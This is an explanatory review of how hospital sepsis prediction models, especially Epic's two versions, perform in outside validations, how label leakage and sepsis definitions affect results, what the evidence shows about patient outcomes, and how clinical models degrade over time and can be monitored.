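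Sepsis develops when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to government figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves survival, but early symptoms are vague. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, intensive care physician Tom Valley says it can be hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. An alert is therefore most useful when staff have not yet noticed that a patient has sepsis.

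More than half of US hospitals and health systems keep patient records in software from Epic Systems, which released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set, staff receive an alert.

### How doctors' suspicions got into the model

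Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Karandeep Singh, who helped audit the model at the University of Michigan, explains that Epic identified sepsis cases by their billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In effect, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The alert was meant to help them recognise it sooner, including in patients they would otherwise miss, but cases that nobody recognised had no billing code for the model to learn from.

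The model could predict this proxy through a shortcut, because its inputs included antibiotics. Suppose two patients have the same fever and pulse. A doctor worried about the first orders antibiotics, so her score rises and the alert arrives after the doctor has acted. Nobody has noticed how ill the second patient is, so his record contains no order and his score stays low. The model would look accurate on the first patient and miss the second, who needed the alert more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this problem *label leakage*.

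### The first audit

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while its developer, Epic, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so Tech Brew (2021) was wrong to interpret the result as meaning that the model was correct 63 percent of the time.

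Epic's sepsis model flagged 6,971 hospital stays at a threshold of 6, within the company's recommended range of 5 to 8. Of these stays, 843, or 12 percent, involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. In 660 of the 843 cases, staff gave antibiotics before the sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The alerts could not have prompted this treatment, because the audit excluded stays in which alerts could have reached staff. An alert might have sped up treatment in the other 183 cases, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

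Epic disputed the findings in a statement that appears in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses, that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals do before switching the model on, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The first objection doesn't affect the AUROC, which is independent of the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed. The objection about tuning is stronger, since the second version of the model relies on it. Whether 183 patients justify nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much work each alert causes and what alternatives the hospital has.

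Epic also compared its model with SIRS, a simple set of warning signs. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model found more sepsis cases while alerting for 27 percent fewer patients. This was the company's own analysis, but the comparison is fair to ask for because a hospital that switches off a poor alert may go back to a worse one.

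Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because Epic and the auditors had defined sepsis differently. An independent study that, like Epic's, relied on diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83. Much of the gap between Epic's figures and the audit's could therefore come from the different definitions.

### Scores from before treatment

Kamran and colleagues kept the definition fixed and changed only which scores they counted. For 77,582 stays at the same hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, they took each patient's highest score before a given moment. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of the stays. The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen.

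| Scores counted | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of clinical suspicion as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed an order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before that order, the model ranked patients by risk no better than chance. About 5 percent of its alerts at that stage were correct, roughly the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert gave staff no new information.

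Part of this fall is unrelated to any shortcut. Any model has less data early in a stay, and the typical sepsis patient's record held 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Patients without sepsis also had more time to reach a high score. They stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours.

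To allow for such effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographic data and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. By a rough estimate, then, more than half of the loss in Epic's model would have occurred without any reliance on orders. The extra loss suggests that Epic's model did rely on them.

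The results for individual orders support the same conclusion. AUROC fell to 0.53 when the team counted only scores from before a blood culture was ordered, which doctors tend to do when they strongly suspect a serious infection. It was still 0.61 before an order for fluids. A more direct test would delete the orders from a patient's record and rerun the model, as researchers did when they erased markers from X-rays. Kamran and colleagues could not do this because they worked with scores already stored by the hospital's system.

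Version 1 is mainly an example of a fault that was present from the start but took years to discover. Its weights did not change, and antibiotics were always among its inputs. The Michigan data begin in 2018, the year it was released, but the audit appeared in 2021 and the test that traced the problem to doctors' orders appeared in 2024. Performance may also have declined somewhat, because the training data were already several years old. The pandemic caused a separate and sudden problem, a rise in spurious alarms that led the same hospital to switch the alert off.

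### Nine more hospitals and a meta-analysis

*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a larger test of version 1, on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the results for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest values had the most sepsis, about 12 percent of encounters, and the two with the highest had between 4 and 5 percent. The pattern was weaker among the other five hospitals, but it suggests that the model performed worse where many patients were very ill.

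Patel and colleagues combined these results with the two Michigan studies and estimated an average AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below the range Epic reported. The average has limited meaning because the hospitals differ so much. The Michigan studies also overlap in time, so the analysis probably counts many hospital stays twice. All three studies tested version 1 of the alert.

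Epic's other prediction tools varied in how closely outside tests matched Epic's own results. The tool that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate had an average AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as Epic's figure of 0.80. The tool that predicts death within a longer period, to help plan end-of-life care, averaged 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. But two of its three outside studies covered only cancer patients, and the third, on a broader group of older adults, found 0.82.

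In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the meta-analysis mostly covered first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. This is correct for the sepsis model, but Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2.

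### The second version

STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported in October 2022, based on company documents, that Epic was changing the model. Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. It also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and replaced a single weighted sum with a large set of decision trees.

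In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. Each had tuned the model to its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

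| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before the criteria for sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Correct alerts at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

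Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients and was clearly worse than version 2, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and 7 to 14 percent of its alerts correct. More importantly, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. It should have fallen far more if the model relied mostly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

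Epic changed several things at once, so this comparison can't show which change helped most. Local tuning is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 without it at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86 by the usual method of scoring each stay (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

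The new definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which Wong and colleagues used, still depends on doctors' behaviour. A patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs are failing. If nobody treats a patient with sepsis, the record counts as a case without sepsis, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm.

Live alerts could also inflate the results by prompting staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because they found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, and staff had already worked with alerts from the old one.

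Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. They ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US. Under Sepsis-3, its AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. A second measure, which gives more weight to the share of correct alerts, improved in that analysis, perhaps because sepsis was more common among the patients included. The drop in AUROC deserves a closer look, but 0.75 is still well above the 0.47 of version 1.

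Version 2 is also unreliable at the start of some hospital stays. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model gives no reliable warning for those patients before their sepsis begins.

These studies also give little evidence of how long the improvement will last. Wong and colleagues began collecting data at each site right after the site tuned the model and switched it on. They reported one overall result per site, for periods from two months at Emory to about 17 months at OHSU. Dutta and colleagues calculated AUROC week by week and saw no decline, but their study lasted less than six months. Tests of replica sepsis models on a decade of records address that question more directly.

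### Why most alerts are still wrong

The Michigan figures show how a model with a respectable AUROC can produce so many false alarms. At a sepsis rate of 4.1 percent, 410 of every 10,000 patients there would have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 60 percent, the model would flag 246 of them. With a specificity of 83 percent, it would also flag 17 percent of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, or about 1,630.

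| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 246 | 1,630 | 1,876 |
| No alert | 164 | 7,960 | 8,124 |
| Total | 410 | 9,590 | 10,000 |

About 13 percent of the alerts (246 of 1,876) are correct. The model wrongly flags a fairly small share of the patients without sepsis, but there are 23 times as many of them as patients with sepsis. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model could flag no more than 246 patients without sepsis, which would require a specificity of 97.4 percent. Specificity at MetroHealth was closer to that, at 96 percent, so a larger share of the alerts there was correct even though sepsis was less than half as common.

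The same score also means different things at different hospitals, which the AUROC does not show. A threshold of 14 caught 60 percent of cases at Michigan, while at Emory a threshold of 37 caught the same share. Michigan would have missed more than 40 percent of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have received more false alarms with Michigan's.

These percentages count each hospital stay once, although the model scores each patient every 15 minutes and may raise many alerts for one patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

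Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluating the model once per hospital stay overstates its accuracy. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms did not count. Patients without sepsis tended to have short stays, which left little time for a false alarm. When the team evaluated the scores hour by hour instead, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5 to 4 percent. The hourly method also depends on choices, such as how far ahead the model should predict, but it is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

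Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could block a later, well-timed alert. Without silencing, though, staff may stop responding. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). It attributes this to workload as well as to the model's errors.

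### What counts as sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers have to infer it from patient records. The usual definitions serve different purposes, and Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same patients and scores. The last column uses thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
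| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The sepsis definition with the best AUROC did not have the most correct alerts, because far fewer patients met it. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore publish quite different results for the same model without either making a mistake. Version 2 also has an advantage under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained to predict.

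Even a perfect prediction of Sepsis-3 could come too late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, surveyed 153 clinicians, using descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, half of the correct alerts came less than 3.4 hours before that point, so many would have arrived after the surveyed clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

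Doctors on a busy ward may act later than they would recommend when reading a written case, so an alert that is late by their own standard could still speed up care. Among the correct alerts that Wong and colleagues counted as coming before clinicians recognized sepsis, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first relevant order, depending on the site.

### A model that worked well elsewhere

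Sepsis models can perform well at new hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, on 205,005 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites.

Emergency departments are a favourable place to test such a model because they see everyone from people with minor injuries to the critically ill. Dutta and colleagues tested how well Epic's version 2 predicted sepsis within eight hours, and its AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients already have abnormal results. The figures for Sepsis Watch therefore don't prove that it is better than Epic's second version, but they show that a sepsis model can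 keep ranking patients well in a different kind of hospital, which Epic's first version often failed to do.

Sepsis Watch also produced false alarms despite its high AUROC. Its average precision, roughly the share of correct alerts averaged over different thresholds, was between 18 and 25 percent, compared with 24 percent for Epic's version 2 at Mass General Brigham.

### What happens to patients

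Few studies have measured whether sepsis alerts help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies looked at how an alert affected real care. The largest was about TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University.

TREWS learns from five years of patient records, but at the request of doctors and nurses, the version in use alerts staff only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which leaves less time to prevent damage. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Staff evaluated 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those. The system caught 82 percent of sepsis cases. These figures are much better than Epic's but not directly comparable, because sepsis is easier to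 identify after organ dysfunction appears, and clinicians' confirmations are a different standard from a definition that researchers apply afterwards.

In a study of more than 590,000 encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The researchers followed patients forward in time but did not randomly assign whether clinicians responded within three hours. Staff on an overstretched ward might be slower to answer alerts and slower with everything else, so their patients could do worse even if the alert made no difference. The result is consistent with a real benefit, but it does not show what would have happened without TREWS.

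Studies that compare death rates before and after a hospital introduces an alert can show a fall simply because staff diagnose more mild cases. For example, a hospital might diagnose 100 cases of sepsis in a year, and 20 of the patients die. If the next year brings the same 100 cases and 20 deaths, but staff watching for sepsis also diagnose 50 milder cases with one death, the death rate falls from 20 to 14 percent although nobody received better treatment. Dutta and colleagues consider one study open to this kind of bias, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 percent after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model.

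Randomised studies avoid both problems, and one supports Epic's first version. MetroHealth reports that when staff could see the alert, patients in its emergency department received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. In Thailand, a trial of a different model found that 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving when staff had the alert, compared with about 60 percent under standard care.

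The MetroHealth result suggests that version 1 could be useful even if it followed doctors' suspicions. The model may have worked better in that emergency department than at Michigan. The alert also went to pharmacists, who could have sped up antibiotics that a doctor was already considering. Even a model that detects only suspicion could save time this way if staff are slow to act on it. But another study that Kamran and colleagues cite found that Epic's model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

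The evidence on version 2 so far covers its predictions, not its effect on patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and staff never saw the scores that Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues analysed.

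## Deployed models followed over months and years

To find out whether a model fails gradually, researchers have to leave it unchanged and measure it repeatedly. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months. In the longer studies, many models got worse over time, some slowly and some suddenly, while others hardly changed for years. Where researchers looked for a cause, they often found a change in how a hospital recorded its data.

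### Four hospital systems over two years

Kopanitsa followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody retrained them or moved their alert thresholds in that time, so any change in performance had to come from the patients, the data or the way staff worked. The table gives each system's results before deployment, in its first six months of use, and after that.

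| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within a day | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

Calibration and ranking both got worse in all four systems. In Systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within the first six months, while ranking had hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the decline late. System D's ranking declined the most of the four, and its calibration declined the least.

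System A's final calibration slope was 0.71, and its intercept, which captures a general tendency to predict too high or too low, had fallen to −0.36. If both figures come from the same fit, a predicted risk of 80 percent corresponded to a real risk of about 65 percent, and a predicted 5 percent to about 8 percent. With the same slope and an intercept of zero, the real risks would be about 73 and 11 percent.

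Performance declined gradually rather than in steps, but some of the loss seems to have been there from the start. Averaged over the four systems, the slope was 0.08 below its original value in the first three months of use, 0.11 below in the first six and 0.14 below in the first nine. If the loss had grown steadily from zero, the nine-month average would have been three times the three-month average. Extending the trend back to the first day gives a loss of roughly 0.05, perhaps because live data are less complete than the records used for validation.

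In Systems A and B, calibration was worse in periods when more inputs were missing or late. These were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished forms. In System D, calibration was most strongly associated with changes in the set of available inputs. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with calibration in any of the four systems.

Much of the decline may therefore be due to a data fault rather than a misread goal. A model that receives no recent blood pressure will predict badly whatever rule it has learned. Both problems can also contribute to the same failure. Staff take more measurements from patients they are worried about, so a model can learn to treat a missing value as a sign of good health. That shortcut fails if values go missing because a computer system is slow. Rerunning the unchanged models on the completed records would show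 how much of the loss came from missing and late data, but not whether the underlying problem was a data fault or a misread goal.

The systems may also have appeared to get worse because they prompted treatment that prevented the outcomes they predicted. System A puts high-risk patients on a list for the ward team. If early treatment then prevents a transfer to intensive care, the record shows a high predicted risk and no transfer, and the calibration slope falls. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but did not model it. It can hardly explain why System C's slope also fell, though by less than A's or B's, because C's outcome is a confirmed diagnosis that treatment would not prevent.

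This is the most direct evidence of gradual failure in deployed medical AI, but it comes from one author and one organisation, and the systems are anonymous. The links between missing data and calibration are only associations. Each system has at most 24 monthly data points, and any two things that change steadily for two years will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. However, missing and late inputs were still associated with worse calibration in an analysis that pooled the four systems and adjusted for a steady trend over time.

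### A sudden change that looks gradual

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between MIT and the news outlet STAT, followed sepsis models through a decade of records. Commercial models are secret, so the team built replicas of two companies' models, Epic's and Dascena's, from the published lists of their inputs. Dascena's list consisted of six vital signs and the patient's age. The team trained the replicas on intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients.

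| Replica | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic's inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, Dascena's inputs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

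The first network's AUROC fell almost to chance after the hospital switched to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes in October 2015. The network had learned only the old codes for nine chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, and could not use the new ones. When the team removed the codes and retrained the network, its final AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.671.

The codes had added very little from the start. When the team trained and tested the network on patients from all years mixed together, its AUROC was 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them. Someone running only this ordinary kind of test would have had no reason to leave the codes out and no sign that they would later hurt the network's performance.

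The figure for 2014–2016 combines 21 months before the switch with 15 months after it. A network that failed abruptly at the switch would therefore have an intermediate score for that period and its lowest score for the next, as this one did. With only four points plotted, an abrupt failure looks like a gradual decline. The public database gives only a three-year range for each patient's treatment, so it cannot show how performance changed from month to month.

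The switch does not explain the whole decline. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, lost about 0.08 with or without the codes, and the network without codes also declined in the last period. Over the decade, the hospital took fewer samples to test for bacteria. Screening tests for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86 percent, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to intensive care. Since the Sepsis-3 definition depends on such tests, the models may have scored worse partly because the hospital's recording of sepsis had changed, even if the illness had not. Yang and colleagues showed that these changes coincided but did not test whether one caused the other, and they warn that their results do not directly reflect the performance of the commercial products.

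Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, found similar breaks in cancer data. They simulated a hospital training a model in each past year and then continuing to use it. In 1988, US cancer registries added new fields describing the extent of a tumour, and in 2003 they removed them. Models that predicted five-year survival improved sharply in 1988, and several got sharply worse in 2003. For lung cancer, models trained on the registry's whole history avoided the drop seen in those trained only on the latest four years, probably because they had also learned to use older fields.

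Zhou and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the same Boston hospital's records, and AUROC stayed roughly stable. One reason could be that a death is recorded regardless of how many tests doctors order, but the recording of a sepsis case depends on those tests. The three-year date ranges may also have hidden some changes. Predictions of deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant, based on a national database with exact years, were stable too.

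### How common decline is

The most quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets and found that performance degraded with age in 91 percent of the 128 pairs. For each pair, the team ran 20,000 simulations in which they trained the model on a year of data, then compared its error after a random amount of time with its error at the start.

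The models predicted the weather in Basel, delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, and waiting times at four outpatient clinics. None of them made a diagnosis. The 91 percent figure combines mild and severe degradation. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the figure is not an estimate of how many medical tools will get worse.

Some models declined gradually, while others did well for a long time and then failed abruptly, even though the team had excluded data in which the quantity being predicted changed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, but a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. So the speed of decline depends on the model as well as the data. Among Yang's replicas, the change of codes also hurt the neural network far more than logistic regression.

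Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, used the claims of more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year's data and one on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. This comparison shows whether a model trained on newer data would do better. A fall in one model's score doesn't show this, because the score can also fall when patients become harder to predict, and then a new model would do no better.

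Of 1,010 such comparisons, 9.7 percent showed that the older model was meaningfully worse across the whole population. In 93.0 percent, Ji and colleagues found some group of patients for whom it was worse. The 93.0 percent figure should be read with caution because an algorithm searched for the group where the older model did worst compared with the new one. The team confirmed each result on patients the search had not used, so these are not just chance findings. But the algorithm could define a group partly by its outcome, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, and a hospital cannot identify such a group in advance. The results also cover only one year of model ageing at a time.

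Some studies have found little or no decline. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* reports that after a hospital introduced an AI system, the share of nodule diagnoses that were modified showed no significant trend over three years (7.2, 8.4 and 6.1 percent). This share measures the system's accuracy only indirectly. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes an alert that, according to an informal check, remained stable for about eight months after its planned evaluation ended.

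Reviews sometimes describe a fault that was present from the start as drift. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) presents Epic's first sepsis model as a clear case of performance declining over time. But the Michigan audit that exposed the model's weakness covered less than a year and gave one overall result, so it could not have shown a decline.

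### What the pandemic did

COVID-19 changed hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
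| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a larger share of them would have triggered alerts even if the model had worked perfectly. The cancellations alone cannot explain why the total number of alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by a third. But COVID-19 also made many patients severely ill, and the study did not check whether the alerts were correct, so it does not show how much the model's accuracy changed. It does show a sudden increase in the burden on staff, which led the University of Michigan to switch off the alerts.

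Other models went through the pandemic without such a surge. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained six models to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, using records up to 2017 or 2018, then tested them on patients up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to alter the models' estimated usefulness for decisions.

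Before training, the team removed inputs that predict an illness for the wrong reasons, such as unrelated laboratory tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. This may have made the models more durable, but the study had no comparison models that kept those inputs. The test was also lenient, because the team counted an alert as correct even if it came after the illness had begun. Most of the authors work for Dedalus, which sells hospital software.

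Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth to simulate a model that predicts which children will need a bed. The sum of the predicted probabilities for a day is the expected number of admissions. With a model trained once, on data from 2018–2019, this number was wrong by an average of 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 children a day. Western Australia had its largest wave of COVID-19 in early 2022, and most of the deterioration came after January of that year, with the model increasingly predicting too few admissions.

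Over the same five years, the model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. It still ranked children fairly well by their likelihood of admission, but a manager relying on it would have been short of beds. As in Kopanitsa's Systems A and B, the predicted risks deteriorated more than the ranking.

### How long a slow decline takes to show

Suppose a hospital checks 500 of a model's predictions against the patients' outcomes each month, and 92 percent are right. The monthly figure has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. The difference between two months has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.7 points. Two months must differ by about 3.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

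If accuracy falls by 0.4 points a month, as in the earlier example of a fading cue, it takes about nine months to fall that far. By then the model has made about 90 more errors in the checked cases than it would have at a steady 92 percent. The hospital still has only about an even chance of getting a significant result at that point, and it would have to wait more than a year to raise that chance to 80 percent.

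Better methods reveal the decline sooner. Fitting a line through all ten monthly results from those nine months would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Checking 2,000 cases a month instead of 500 would roughly halve the time needed to detect it by comparing two months. Comparing months from different seasons can mislead, though. Vela and colleagues found that some models' errors rose and fell over the year even when the quantity they predicted showed no obvious seasonal pattern, so a model that does worse in July than in January may recover by the next January.

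Hospitals also have to wait for the outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but typically confirmed System C's diagnoses only after two to eight weeks. Each month's results are delayed by at least that long, and the model keeps making predictions in the meantime.

Patient outcomes may reflect treatment that the model prompted, so Fosset and colleagues distinguish monitoring a model's predictions from monitoring what happens to patients. A model can stay accurate yet stop helping because staff no longer respond to its alerts. It can also become less accurate without harming anyone, if staff have learned which predictions to ignore. Death rates and lengths of stay can reveal a lost benefit, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether the model was responsible.

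### Warning signs that need no outcomes

As soon as a model runs, a hospital can check for signs of trouble by counting missing or late inputs and alerts, and by seeing whether the model's scores are higher or lower than usual. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late inputs increased before or at the same time as calibration worsened, which makes them a promising early warning.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe such monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 of its own image-processing algorithms. A weekly count showed that two of them had stopped running. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the descriptions used to route them automatically. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving images after a change to the computer systems.

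Both failures were abrupt, and a count of zero is hard to overlook. The count would not change if an algorithm kept running but drew the outline in the wrong place. To catch such errors, the clinic relies on staff reports and, for three algorithms, on a record of how specialists corrected the output. The clinic began systematic monitoring in 2024, although it had used some of the algorithms since 2019.

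More elaborate methods test for changes in the inputs. In Perth, Williams and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish recent visits from those in the original training data. If the two sets were alike, its AUROC would be about 0.5. For visits from 2022 onwards it was between 0.92 and 0.99, so the inputs had clearly changed, and the bed predictions had deteriorated over the same period. A hospital could have detected the change in inputs without waiting to learn which children were admitted.

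However, a change in the inputs does not reliably show that performance has dropped. In simulations by Vela's team, some models stayed accurate while their data drifted, and others failed on data that seemed stable. The neural network failed and the linear model didn't, even though their data was identical, so a detector that examined only the data would have given the same result for both.

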